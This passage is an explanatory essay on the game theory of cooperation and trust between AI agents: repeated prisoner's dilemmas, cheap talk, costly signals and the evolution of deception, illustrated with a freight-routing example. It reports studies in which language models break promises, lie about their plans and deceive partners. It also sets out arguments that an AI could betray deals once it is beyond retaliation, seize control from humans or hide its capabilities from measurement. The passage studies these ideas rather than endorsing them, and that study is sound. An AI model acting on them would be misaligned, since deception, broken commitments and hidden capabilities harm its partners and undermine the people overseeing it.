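3 + 5*r* + (1 − *r*) = 4 + 4*r*.

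Defecting in both weeks would have given it 5 + 1 = 6, so it prefers to cooperate in week 1 if *r* is at least 1/2. In longer exchanges a much smaller doubt is enough, and Kreps and colleagues describe an equilibrium where both agents cooperate until the last few rounds. If either defects earlier, the other concludes that the defector is selfish, and cooperation ends.

But defecting from the start can also be an equilibrium when each agent doubts the other's goals. Even agents certain of each other's goodwill cooperate only if each expects the other to. Mistrust can therefore prevent well-disposed agents from cooperating in a long exchange, just as it can in a single round.

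### Tests with people

Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the 1982 theory by changing the chance that people were playing against a tit-for-tat computer. Participants made 200 choices in one of four versions of the experiment:

| Version | Games | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 200 games of one round | A different person each time |
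| Partners | 20 games of ten rounds | The same person throughout a game |
| Computer0 | 20 games of ten rounds | A person, or a tit-for-tat computer with probability 0.1% |
| Computer50 | 20 games of ten rounds | A person, or a tit-for-tat computer with probability 50% |

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), who reanalysed five experiments of this kind, summarise the results in their *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. People cooperated most in Computer50 and least in Strangers. Partners and Computer0 fell in between, with no statistically significant difference between them. By the end of the session, people cooperated more than 60% of the time in the first round of a ten-round game. The rate stayed above 50% for at least six rounds and fell below 10% in the last. Among strangers, it was below 30% in the final ten games.

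This is roughly the pattern that the theory describes, and people cooperated more when tit-for-tat opponents were more likely. But ten rounds are too few for the theory to guarantee any cooperation. Defection was more tempting in this experiment than under the standard payoffs, with *a* about 2.67 and *b* about −1.33. Under the 1982 formula, imitation is certain only while more than 23 rounds remain, even with *q* = 0.5. The results are therefore evidence that people choose a cooperative pattern when the theory allows one.

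Reputation also can't explain why strangers cooperated. They never met the same person twice in a row, yet Andreoni and Miller found that their cooperation didn't decline over 200 games. *Altruism in Experiments* (Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund, 2007) reports an estimate that about 20% of participants had to be genuinely altruistic to explain the findings, so a selfish participant who suspected that some opponents were altruistic was right.

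Other experiments fit the theory less well. Cooper and colleagues compared one-round games with ten-round games and estimated that 12% to 13% of their participants were altruists. Cooperation in the ten-round games fell more slowly than the reputation model predicted, and altruism didn't explain the pattern either. In an experiment by Cox and colleagues, one player moved first in each round, and some first movers saw how their opponent had behaved in earlier games. This information increased cooperation, though it should have reduced it if cooperation depended on uncertainty about the opponent.

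Experience makes people defect earlier, but only up to a point. Embrey and colleagues found that players learn to cooperate until a certain round and then defect, and that this round comes earlier with practice among pairs who start by cooperating. Mao and colleagues had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. Players initially began defecting earlier as they gained experience, but cooperation had mostly stabilised by the end of the first week. About 40% of the players never defected first, even when this lowered their earnings considerably.

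Kagel and McGee had teams of two play the game and recorded their discussions. The teams tried to defect one round before their opponents, but didn't consider that their opponents might be planning the same thing. Software agents that reason further ahead could start defecting earlier than people do. The routing agent therefore can't use these experiments to predict how many weeks a selfish forecasting agent will cooperate.

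### When a partner can no longer retaliate

An exchange with no fixed end can still have a last round for one of the agents. Suppose the freight company is secretly building its own forecasting system. Once the routing agent can get 3 points a week from that system without the exchange, the threat of retaliation no longer deters it, just as the threat can't deter a retailer that has an equally good alternative carrier. The routing agent therefore defects as soon as the system is ready.

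*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, applies this reasoning to an AI that makes a deal while people can still shut it down. If the AI later becomes so powerful that nobody can punish it, it has no practical reason to keep its side of the deal. The page argues that people could rely on such a deal only if they could read the AI's mind well enough to predict what it would do later.

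Its notes on game theory give historical examples. European powers made treaties with Native American tribes. Once the tribes could no longer resist, the Europeans drove some of them off the land the treaties had left them. For the Europeans, the game had reached its last round. In eighteenth-century India, the East India Company backed Mir Jafar, the commander of Bengal's forces, to become the province's ruler. Soon afterwards, the company effectively ruled Bengal itself.

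As counterexamples, the notes mention some European groups that mostly kept their treaties and some rulers who generously rewarded foreign supporters they no longer needed. A handful of selected cases can't show how often power leads to betrayal, but they do show that a long record of dealings may not prevent it, and that the stronger side's values can matter a great deal once retaliation is impossible.

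A weaker agent may sensibly cooperate even if it knows betrayal is coming. Suppose the routing agent has a probability *h* each week of becoming immune to retaliation and defecting. When that happens, the forecasting agent gets 0 that week and 1 a week from then on. It could instead defect first, which would give it 5 points now if the routing agent is still cooperating, and 1 a week after that. At δ = 0.9, the forecasting agent does better by cooperating as long as *h* is below about 32%.

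The answer changes if the betrayal is very damaging. If betrayal would leave the forecasting agent with −50 points that week instead of 0, the agent should keep cooperating only if *h* is below about 3%. Above that, it does better by ending cooperation first, even though the routing agent may never have become immune.

Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, identifies shifts in power as a possible cause of conflict between people and AI systems. Both sides would prefer a peaceful bargain to war, but a side that is rapidly gaining power can't credibly promise to keep to today's terms. Goldstein expects the problem to be severe with AI because its capabilities may increase in sudden jumps and are hard to measure. Wars between people have a similar cause. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, note that without enforcement, either side may exploit a peace treaty after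 signing it.

The weaker side's fear can also cause the conflict. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models human authorities who choose whether to trust an advanced AI. If the AI would do at least as well by seizing control as by staying peaceful, the model has no stable peaceful outcome, because the authorities would act first. This result depends on the authorities knowing the AI's incentive. In practice they would have to guess, and could attack an AI that never intended to seize control.

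### Uncertain endings, onlookers and rising stakes

Uncertainty about when an exchange will end makes cooperation easier to sustain. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation becomes possible even when the players always know the number of rounds to within one, and almost always know it exactly. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* reports that, in experiments, people cooperated more when games ended at random than when every game had a fixed length equal to the random games' average.

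A random end helps less against a shift in power if the stronger agent can tell when the shift has happened. That agent has to be uncertain, because it is the one deciding whether to defect. Suppose the routing agent believes it will get 3 points a week after a betrayal, but sees a probability *u* that its partner can still hold it down to 1. At δ = 0.9, cooperation earns 30 points and betrayal earns an expected

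5 + 9[*u* + 3(1 − *u*)] = 32 − 18*u*.

The routing agent therefore keeps cooperating if *u* is at least 1/9. A weaker agent can partly protect itself by hiding how much it can still retaliate, or by making a harmless test look like a real shift in power. This protection is harder to achieve when the stronger agent expects to gain more. If the stronger agent expects 5 points a week after a successful betrayal, *u* must be at least 5/9.

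Onlookers can also deter betrayal. Suppose the routing agent is no longer deterred by the forecasting agent but has a similar exchange with a second retailer's agent. Betraying the forecasting agent gains it 2 points. If the second retailer's agent hears of the betrayal and stops cooperating, the routing agent loses 2 points a week for an expected nine more weeks, or 18 in total. The deterrent works if the chance of this is at least 1/9. In an experiment by Kamei and Putterman in which people could choose their partners, participants built reputations for cooperating when enough of each player's past conduct was shown, though they still defected more near the end.

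The treaties with Native American tribes show how this deterrent can fail. The notes on the website suggest that the European powers didn't have a spotless reputation to lose, and that any damage they expected from betraying foreigners didn't stop them. Reputation also matters only to an agent that still needs other partners, so it wouldn't restrain an AI powerful enough to need nobody.

Agents can also start with small stakes and raise them gradually, so that an early betrayal does little damage. But a selfish agent may then wait for the larger stakes. Suppose all payoffs grow by a factor *g* each week, and the agent values next week's points at a fraction *d* of this week's. Measured above mutual defection, it can take 4 points now, or cooperate for 2 now and take 4*g* next week. It waits if 2 + 4*dg* is at least 4, that is, if

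*d* ≥ 1/(2*g*).

With constant stakes, agents with *d* below 1/2 defect at once. If the stakes double every week, only those with *d* below 1/4 do. Agents with *d* between 1/4 and 1/2 cooperate while the stakes are rising and defect when the stakes stop rising, which is when their partner has the most to lose.

A long trial at low stakes exposes more of them. Suppose the stakes are one sixteenth of normal during the trial, then rise to the full amount at a time the agent knows in advance. An agent with *d* = 0.4 will wait out a four-week trial to defect at full stakes, but it will defect immediately if the trial lasts five weeks. No trial of this kind exposes an agent with *d* above 1/2, because such an agent would rather keep cooperating for as long as retaliation works.

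Starting small is also less useful when each step gives one agent more control over the other. A retailer might first let the freight company's agent plan deliveries, then choose suppliers, then manage the retailer's accounts. The retailer can reverse the early steps if something goes wrong. But at some point it may hand over what it would need to retaliate, and the agent's good conduct until then doesn't show what it will do next. Goldstein proposes capping increases in AI capabilities, which would limit the shift in power itself. To enforce such a cap, people would need a reliable way to measure capabilities that an AI might have reason to hide.

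## Promises and signals that a deceiver can copy

An agent that wants its partner's trust can ask for it. Game theorists call a message cheap talk when it binds nobody and sending it has no direct effect on payoffs. Suppose the two agents will trade only once, for the standard payoffs, and the forecasting agent first announces that it will cooperate. The routing agent still gets a higher payoff from defecting, whether or not it believes the announcement.

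The announcement doesn't reveal the forecasting agent's plans either. An agent that intends to cooperate wants the routing agent to cooperate too, because its own payoff would rise from 0 to 3. An agent that intends to defect wants this even more, because its payoff would rise from 1 to 5. Both kinds of agent make the same announcement, which is another case of pooling.

Words can carry information when the speaker has no reason to lie. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a company with a demanding job that suits able workers and another that would bore them. If each applicant wants the job that suits her, she tells the truth about her ability and the company can believe her. If the demanding job pays so well that everyone wants it, everyone claims to be able and the company learns nothing from the claim. Farrell and Rabin call a claim self-signalling if the speaker wants the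 listener to believe it only when it is true. When the speaker's and listener's interests conflict only mildly, vague statements can still be credible, because the next higher claim may exaggerate more than the speaker wants.

### Talk in the stag hunt

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag is the best choice only if the other hunter does the same. Two agents are in this position if they dislike betrayal so much that defecting on a cooperator is worth only 2 to them instead of 5. If the forecasting agent promises to cooperate and the routing agent believes it, the forecasting agent does best by keeping its word.

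Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that even this promise may be empty. A forecasting agent that has decided to play safe and defect still prefers a partner that cooperates, because it then gets 2 instead of 1, so it would make the promise whatever it planned to do. In Aumann's own example, two players get 9 each if both cooperate and 7 each if both play safe. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile only for a player who is at least 7/8 sure that the other will cooperate.

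Joseph Farrell replied that Aumann's objection is compelling if players choose their moves before they speak, but that a player who speaks before choosing, and expects the other to believe the promise, has good reason to keep it. Schlag and Vida (2020), in *Believing When Credible*, later developed a theory of credible messages in which timing also matters.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested both arguments on students in Barcelona, using stag hunts with payoffs like Aumann's. One player in each pair could send a written message about what they intended to do. When senders wrote the message before choosing a move, both players cooperated in 86% of pairs, compared with 13% to 21% without messages. When senders chose first, the results were erratic and not very different from those without messages.

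An experiment by Clark and colleagues, which Charness describes, gives Aumann's doubt more support. Both players sent messages. After both had announced cooperation, players cooperated only 50% of the time in Aumann's kind of game. They cooperated 96% of the time in a stag hunt where playing safe gives the same payoff whatever the other player does, so a player who plans to play safe has no reason to lie.

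Charness also ran a one-round prisoner's dilemma, in which the messages did not predict who would cooperate. Of the 90 senders, 71 promised to cooperate, and 7 of those 71 did. Of the 19 who said they would defect, 2 cooperated, which is almost the same rate.

Talk can help agents with hidden goals coordinate even if it doesn't reveal those goals. Suppose 60% of agents dislike betrayal and are willing to cooperate if they expect at least a 50% chance that their partner will too. The rest always defect, but every agent promises to cooperate. If the agents that dislike betrayal treat an exchange of promises as a cue to cooperate, each can expect a 60% chance that its partner will cooperate, which is enough. Without a cue, their doubts about each other might have kept them all defecting. If only 40% dislike betrayal, promises don't help, because no message can raise that share.

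### Secret handshakes and changing tags

In 1990 the economist Arthur Robson described how a signal could let cooperators get started in a population of defectors. A few agents send an arbitrary signal, called the secret handshake. They cooperate with any partner that also sends it and defect on everyone else. With the standard payoffs, they get 3 a round from each other and 1 from the rest, while the defectors get 1 from everybody, so the newcomers do better as soon as there are two of them. Unlike tit-for-tat, the handshake works even when two agents play only one round.

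The handshake stops working once defectors learn to send the signal. A mimic that sends it and then defects gets 5 from each handshaker, more than the 3 handshakers get from each other. Mimics therefore spread until the signal no longer predicts cooperation and everyone defects again. In the stag hunt above, a mimic would get only 2 from a handshaker, so it has no reason to copy the signal, and the handshake can last.

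When defectors copy a signal, cooperators can respond by inventing a new one. *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2007) models this process. Every agent carries one of *K* possible tags and deals only with agents that have the same tag. Partners play the donation game, in which a cooperator gives up *c* so that its partner gains *b*. In one simulation with 50 agents, defectors copied the first tag after about 1,200 learning steps and cooperation collapsed. Cooperators with a second tag took over at around step 4,500, and defectors had copied that tag by about step 6,000.

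Over a long period, cooperators are more common than defectors if

*b*/*c* > (*K* + 1)/(*K* − 1).

The condition comes from comparing a group of cooperators with a group of defectors. If they share a tag, cooperators get *b* − *c* from each other and −*c* from defectors, while defectors get *b* from cooperators and 0 from each other. If their tags differ, cooperators still get *b* − *c* from each other and every other payoff is 0. The second case is *K* − 1 times as common as the first, so the weighted payoffs add up to *K*(*b* − *c*) − *c* for cooperators and *b* for defectors. Cooperators have the advantage when *K*(*b* − *c*) − *c* > *b*, which rearranges to the condition.

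If a forecast takes 1 point from the sender and is worth 4 to the recipient, *b*/*c* is 4. Two tags are enough, because they require a ratio above 3. If the forecast is worth only 2 points, at least four tags are needed.

The formula assumes that an agent is equally likely to switch to any other combination of tag and behaviour, so a defector can become a cooperator with a new tag in a single step. When tag and behaviour change independently, this double change is rare and cooperation becomes much harder. For a tag of ten binary digits, each with a 0.1% chance of changing, cooperation needs a *b*/*c* of about 201 under Traulsen and Nowak's more general formula. The label on an agent card is also separate from the agent's behaviour, although a designer can deliberately change both at once.

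Traulsen and Nowak's model relies on a delay between the appearance of a new tag and the arrival of the first mimic. They note that if a few defectors carry every possible tag at all times, new cooperators have no tag that is free of defectors. A software agent that deliberately copies its partner's tag as soon as it reads it would have the same effect. Tags hold up better when agents deal mainly with neighbours. *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026) found that cheap talk combined with a network structure could sustain cooperation even when agents sometimes picked strategies at random, though this randomness helped less when the temptation to defect was extreme.

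### Signals that cost something

A signal separates honest agents from deceivers only if a deceiver would lose more by sending it than it would gain from being trusted, while an honest agent would lose less than it would gain. A penalty that is the same for every sender can't do this in a single round. An honest agent gains 2 points from being trusted, because it gets 3 from mutual cooperation instead of 1 from mutual defection. A deceiver gains 4, because it gets 5 by defecting against an agent that cooperates, instead of 1. Any penalty large enough to deter the deceiver would also deter the honest agent.

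A fee can still separate agents by how long they intend to stay. At δ = 0.9, an agent that will cooperate throughout gains 20 points from being trusted, because it expects 30 points instead of 10. An agent that plans to defect in the first week and leave gains only 4. Any fee between 4 and 20 points therefore deters the second agent but not the first. It also fails to deter a deceiver that plans to cooperate for years before defecting.

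The economist Robert Frank considered a signal that honest people send without effort. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function, Would He Want One with a Conscience?* (1987), some people have a conscience that makes them cooperate, and it shows in hard-to-fake signs such as blushing. Others can look for these signs, but this takes effort.

Suppose a share *h* of agents have a conscience, and an agent can give up 0.5 points to find a partner that certainly has one. With the standard payoffs, an honest agent that inspects gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and one that accepts any partner gets 3*h* on average, so inspection is worthwhile only when *h* is below 5/6.

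When fewer than five in six agents are honest, honest agents inspect potential partners and deal only with each other. Deceivers can then trade only with other deceivers and get 1 point each, so the honest share grows. Above five in six, honest agents stop inspecting. If 90% of agents are honest, an honest agent averages 2.7 points and a deceiver 4.6, so deceivers spread again. The population therefore settles at around five honest agents in six. If inspection takes 1 point from an agent's payoff, the honest share settles at two thirds instead. If it takes 2 or more, honest agents can't do better than deceivers, and they disappear.

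A visible conscience therefore never eliminates deceivers, because nobody looks for them once they are rare. The model also holds only if the sign is very hard to fake. When everyone inspects, a deceiver that could pass as honest would get 5 points instead of 1, so faking the sign must lower its payoff by more than 4 points.

### What an AI agent can't cheaply fake

A language model's words are much easier to control than an involuntary human signal such as a blush. Developers train the model to produce the words they want, and a user can change its manner with a sentence of instructions. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) used the same small model, Gemma 3 12B, for the honest and deceptive players, with different instructions for each. Even a classifier trained on the words of the deceptive player's private reasoning could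 not detect whether the player meant to betray its partner.

The model's internal activations came closer to an involuntary signal of betrayal. A classifier trained on them perfectly separated deliberate betrayals from cases where the experiment had randomly flipped a cooperative move, though only 25 of the 1,261 cases were random flips. The classifier used activations from when the model was writing its move, so it may have detected a decision already made rather than an earlier intention. It also needs access to the model's internals, which a freight company would not normally have for a retailer's agent.

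Expensive training is a weaker signal than it looks, because a developer pays for it once and can then copy the result. Suppose a developer spends 10,000 points to make an agent pass a test of good character. If each copy gains 4 points by betraying one partner, the deception is profitable after 2,500 betrayals. A record of cooperation takes time to build, but the owner can retrain or replace the agent and keep its name, so the record may describe a program that no longer exists.

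An agent's most convincing signal is to give up the opportunity to deceive. For example, the forecasting agent could deliver its work first and let the routing agent check it before replying. A deceiver can copy this only by doing the work. But then the forecasting agent takes the risk, because the routing agent can take the forecast and send junk in return. A deposit that an agent loses by defecting would avoid this, but somebody would have to hold the money and decide whether the agent defected, as with an enforceable contract.

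### Language models that talk before they play

Experiments with language models have mostly found that talk increases cooperation. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four models play a stag hunt and a public goods game. In a public goods game, players put tokens into a pot that the experimenter multiplies and shares equally. Each token usually returns less than one token to the player who contributed it, so the game resembles a prisoner's dilemma for a group. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested six models on a similar game, with each group made up of five copies of one model.

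| Study | Game | Messages | Cooperation without talk | Cooperation with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madmoun and Lahlou | Stag hunt, four different models | One public word | 0% | 96.7% |
| Madmoun and Lahlou | Stag hunt, two pairs of related models | One public word | 52.2% | 100% |
| Madmoun and Lahlou | Public goods with punishment | Non-binding messages | 48% | 71% |
| Seyedin and colleagues | Public goods | Public messages | 59% | 92% |
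| Seyedin and colleagues | Public goods | Private messages only | 59% | 70% |

Messages were easy to trust in the stag hunt because a player who hunted hare got 3 points whatever the others did, and so had nothing to gain by lying. Aumann's objection therefore didn't apply. In cooperative rounds, 73% of the messages were the word "stag".

More cooperation didn't always leave the players better off. In Madmoun and Lahlou's public goods game, talk raised contributions but cut average earnings over ten rounds from 184 tokens to 128, partly because players spent tokens to punish each other. Each player would have had 200 if nobody had contributed or punished. Talk brought full contributions and higher earnings when the experimenters multiplied the pot by 4. But with four players, each contributed token then returned a full token to its contributor, so there was no longer a dilemma.

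Seyedin and colleagues count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so their figures overstate how much the models gave. The averages also hide large differences between models. Grok 3's cooperation rate rose from 4.5% to 95% once it could talk. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 55.5% of its decisions without talk, but in only 31.5% when all messages were private. Qwen Plus reached just 62% with both public and private messages, and a fifth of its promises were false.

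Results for the prisoner's dilemma itself are more mixed. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that messages helped Llama 4 Maverick keep cooperating but made GPT-4o slightly less cooperative. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), Lorè, Zhu and Heydari let four small models exchange one-sentence messages before each of ten rounds. Across the prisoner's dilemma and three other games, the models changed their move from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. Mutual cooperation rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game.

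Some of that effect probably had little to do with promises, since it was just as large in a game where cooperating is the best move anyway. In one test, Lorè and colleagues replaced the partner's message with irrelevant text. This steadied the model Falcon's choices about as much as the real message did, but for Qwen the real message had a clearly larger effect.

Honest messages can help restore cooperation after accidental defections. Tirapongprasert and colleagues had their agents play 30 rounds and reversed 10% of moves at random. Agents told only to maximise their payoff returned to cooperation after a mutual defection 9% of the time without messages and 22% of the time with them. These agents broke 1.1% of their promises to cooperate, while agents told to be benevolent broke none, partly because they made fewer promises. The benevolent agents intended to cooperate in only a third of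 rounds.

Agents instructed to deceive broke 84% of their promises, a figure that measures how well they followed instructions, not how deceptive the model is by nature. Their messages carried 0.02 bits of information about their next move, compared with about 0.5 bits for the other agents. A message that fully revealed a choice between two equally likely moves would carry one bit. In the two-player game, partners could stop cooperating with a deceiver. In a four-player game where everyone shared the benefits, allowing messages raised the score of a deceiver among three benevolent agents from 3.76 to 7.13 points a round and lowered each of the others' scores from 2.14 to 1.38.

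Models also break promises without being told to deceive. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared agents' stated plans with their next actions in a game where they could attack each other. The statements were false 44% of the time when the rules didn't permit lying and 65% when they did. Agents misled others about their targets more often than they attacked after promising peace.

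In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine models that they had announced a particular move, then asked for their real move in a one-round game. On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of cases. GPT-5 did so in 83% of cases in a public goods game with six possible contributions. An agent that always contributes nothing would also break five announcements in six, so the announcement apparently made no difference to GPT-5's choice. Most models usually broke their word without mentioning it in their reasoning. Because the models hadn't written the announcements themselves, these rates may overstate how often they would break their own promises.

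In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues let groups of five agents write their own announcements over ten rounds. One game was the diner's dilemma, in which players split a restaurant bill equally and each is tempted to order the expensive dish. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 played together, nearly all the agents announced the cheap dish in the first round but ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they truthfully announced the expensive dish. The trust scores they gave each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but their payoffs stayed at the level of mutual defection.

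Llama 4 Maverick behaved as if the others' announcements were commitments. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 points a round, while each Claude agent earned 2.62. When Llama announced last, after seeing all the other messages, its payoff fell to −0.10.

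## Which goals survive when goals cannot be seen

Suppose again that owners copy the agents that earn the most points, and that these agents meet at random for single rounds with the standard payoffs. Each agent chooses its moves according to its own goals, which may have nothing to do with points. Which goals will be common after years of copying?

To study which goals survive, economists use the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari pioneered in 1992. In the short run, each agent does whatever best serves its goals, given what it knows about its partner. In the long run, goals spread if the agents that have them earn more material points. Frank's model of the visible conscience is an early example. In the cycle among always-defect, tit-for-tat and always-cooperate, owners copy fixed strategies instead of goals.

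A goal that sometimes makes an agent pass up points can still earn it more points overall. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) mentions a manager whose contract rewards sales as well as profits. If competing firms choose how much to produce and know each other's contracts, this manager's firm earns more profit than it would under a manager who cared only about profit. Its rivals expect it to produce a lot, so they produce less, which they would not do if the contract were secret.

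### When agents see each other's goals

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, allowed agents to have any goals concerning the two players' moves. They called an outcome stable if a few newcomers with different goals cannot earn more than the existing agents. When agents see each other's goals perfectly, an outcome can be stable only if it is efficient, meaning that no other strategy would give both partners more if both used it. With the standard payoffs, the efficient outcome is mutual cooperation.

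Mutual defection is unstable when agents can see each other's goals. Suppose everyone defects and earns 1 point, and then a few newcomers arrive that don't care what either player does. Any move suits them, so they can defect against the existing agents and cooperate with each other. This is the secret handshake, with their visible goals as the signal. If the newcomers make up a share *y* of the population, they average 1 + 2*y* points, while everyone else still gets 1.

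Cooperation lasts only if the cooperators are hard to exploit. Agents that cooperate with everyone lose to selfish newcomers, which get 5 points from them. Even agents that dislike betrayal are too trusting, because they are willing to cooperate with a partner that does so at least half the time. An indifferent newcomer can cooperate exactly half the time and average 4 points against them, more than the 3 they get from each other.

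Heller and Mohlin's *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (2019) describes a goal that avoids this weakness. An agent with this goal is willing to cooperate only if it is certain that its partner will. Its partners therefore defect against a newcomer that might defect, which gets at most 1 point, while a newcomer that always cooperates gets 3, the same as everyone else.

Stable outcomes need not be efficient if an agent's goals can depend on who its partner is as well as on what both do. Heller and Mohlin report that Herold and Kuzmics showed almost any outcome can then be stable, provided each agent gets more than it could secure by itself. The folk theorem for repeated games allows a similarly wide range of outcomes.

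### When goals are hidden

If nobody can see an agent's goals, those goals can't change how its partners treat it. Each partner responds to what agents do on average, and one unusual agent hardly affects the average. So the agent earns most by defecting, as in any single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

Dekel and colleagues proved that when goals are hidden, stable behaviour must be an equilibrium of the game played for material payoffs. Otherwise an agent could earn more with a different move, and a newcomer whose only goal is to make that move would spread. They also showed that every strict equilibrium, in which any agent that switches alone lowers its own payoff, is stable. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and it is strict, so it is the only stable outcome.

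This result shows which behaviour survives, but not which goals do. In a population of defectors, spiteful agents and agents that dislike betrayal also defect, and earn the same 1 point as selfish ones. Alger and Weibull note that no type can be stable against every other type, because for any type, some other type behaves identically. The mix of hidden goals can therefore change greatly by chance while every agent keeps defecting.

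These goals would matter again if behaviour changed. Suppose agents that dislike betrayal grow by chance to a share *h* above one half and begin to cooperate with everyone. They would average 3*h* points, while selfish agents would average 5*h* + (1 − *h*), or 1 + 4*h*. Selfish agents would then spread until cooperation collapsed.

Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, reached a similar conclusion for finite populations that split into groups to interact. When agents cannot see each other's goals, caring only about one's own payoff is stable in essentially any standard setting, provided there are many groups. In a small population, an agent can also get ahead by harming its rivals. If it gives up 1 point to reduce one rival's score by 10, it gains on the average rival as long as it has fewer than ten rivals.

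### When agents sometimes see each other's goals

Dekel and colleagues also studied agents that see their partner's goals with probability *p* and otherwise learn nothing about them. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) reports their finding that behaviour must still be efficient when *p* is close to 1 and must still be an equilibrium of the material game when *p* is close to 0.

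Being an equilibrium is not always enough, however. Even a tiny *p* can upset mutual defection. Suppose newcomers cooperate only when they recognise their own kind. Existing agents never receive cooperation by mistake, so the newcomers lose nothing against them. When two newcomers meet, each cooperates with probability *p*, and each averages

3*p*² + 5*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + 3*p* − *p*².

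At *p* = 0.01 this is about 1.03 points, slightly more than the 1 point from mutual defection.

Mutual cooperation isn't stable either. If cooperators defect only on agents whose selfish goals they have seen, a selfish agent averages 5(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 5 − 4*p*, which is more than the 3 from mutual cooperation whenever *p* is below 1/2. At higher values, plain selfishness no longer does better than cooperation, but Heller and Mohlin prove that a prisoner's dilemma has no stable state at any *p* between 0 and 1.

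Changing the material payoffs can solve this problem. If every owner fines its agent for defecting on a cooperator, so that the agent gets 2 points instead of 5, mutual cooperation is both efficient and an equilibrium. Heller and Mohlin show that such an outcome is stable at every *p*, including 0. Mutual defection is still a strict equilibrium as well.

Seeing a partner's goals perfectly but rarely has a different effect from always receiving an unreliable clue about them. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that when the signal is almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium is stable, however often agents receive it. Suppose newcomers cooperate when a clue suggests that their partner is also a newcomer, and the clue suggests this in 51% of their meetings with each other and 49% of their meetings with other agents. A newcomer then cooperates with 49% of the defectors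 it meets and averages only 0.51 points against them. While newcomers are rare, almost all their partners are defectors, so they die out. Clues in a language model's tone or wording may well be of this weaker kind.

### Agents that invest in deception

In these models, how well agents can see each other's goals is fixed in advance. Heller and Mohlin recount Robson and Samuelson's objection that agents' signals and others' reactions to them also evolve, so a theory can't simply assume that nobody mimics the signals. Heller and Mohlin therefore let the ability to deceive evolve together with goals.

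In their model each agent has goals and a level of sophistication. Level 1 costs nothing, and every higher level costs more. The same level determines how well an agent deceives others and how well it avoids being deceived. A match works as follows:

1. If one agent has a higher level, it deceives the other with some probability. It then sees the victim's goals perfectly and can make the victim believe anything about its next move. The victim makes the move that is best given this false belief.
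2. If the deception fails, or if both agents have the same level, each sees the other's goals and they play an equilibrium for those goals.
3. The points each agent earns, minus the cost of its level, determine how fast its type spreads.

Suppose everyone is at level 1 and cooperates only with partners that are certain to cooperate. A deceiver that convinces such an agent it will cooperate, and then defects, earns 5 points instead of 3. If the deceiver's level reduces its payoff by *k* points and the deception works with probability *q*, the deceiver averages 3 + 2*q* − *k* points. This is better than honest cooperation if *k*/*q* is below 2.

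Heller and Mohlin call the lowest value of *k*/*q* at any level the effective cost of deception. Mutual cooperation is stable only if the gain from defecting on a cooperator is no greater than this cost. Here is an example with three higher levels:

| Level | Cost *k* | Chance *q* of deceiving a level-1 agent | *k*/*q* | Deceiver's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
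| 3 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

The effective cost is 2.4, so cooperation is stable and every deceiver earns less than 3. If a new tool lowers the cost of level 3 to 0.8, the effective cost falls to 1.6, a level-3 deceiver averages 3.2, and cooperation is no longer stable. Better detection could restore stability. For example, if ordinary agents saw through enough lies that level 3 succeeded only 30% of the time, its *k*/*q* would rise to 2.67. Level 2 would then have the lowest ratio, so the effective cost would be 2.5.

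In this model, however, no agent acquires such protection in advance. As long as everyone cooperates, an agent at a higher level gives up some of its payoff for an ability it never uses, so agents at level 1 do better. A stable cooperative population therefore consists entirely of agents with the least ability to detect deception.

Once deception gives an advantage, it can spread quickly. Suppose the deceivers that give up 0.8 points and succeed half the time cooperate with each other. If they make up a share *x* of the population, they average 3.2 − *x* points. Level-1 agents average 3 − 1.5*x*, because they get 0 whenever a deceiver succeeds. The deceivers' lead grows with their share until they have replaced everyone else. Each then gets 2.2 points, less than the 3 that level-1 agents averaged before deceivers appeared, because each still gives up 0.8 points for a skill that doesn't work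 on other deceivers.

That state isn't stable either. A level-1 agent that always cooperates avoids the payoff reduction that comes with higher levels, and can earn 3 if the others are willing to cooperate with it. In this model, a prisoner's dilemma has no stable state when the ability to deceive reduces an agent's payoff only slightly. Heller and Mohlin suggest, without proving it, that the population may cycle forever between trusting cooperators and a mixture of levels in which agents often fail to cooperate.

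Some assumptions favour deceivers. A victim believes whatever it hears, even if no agent has ever behaved that way, and doesn't become more sceptical after earlier lies. Heller and Mohlin expect cooperation to remain stable if deception is less powerful than these assumptions make it.

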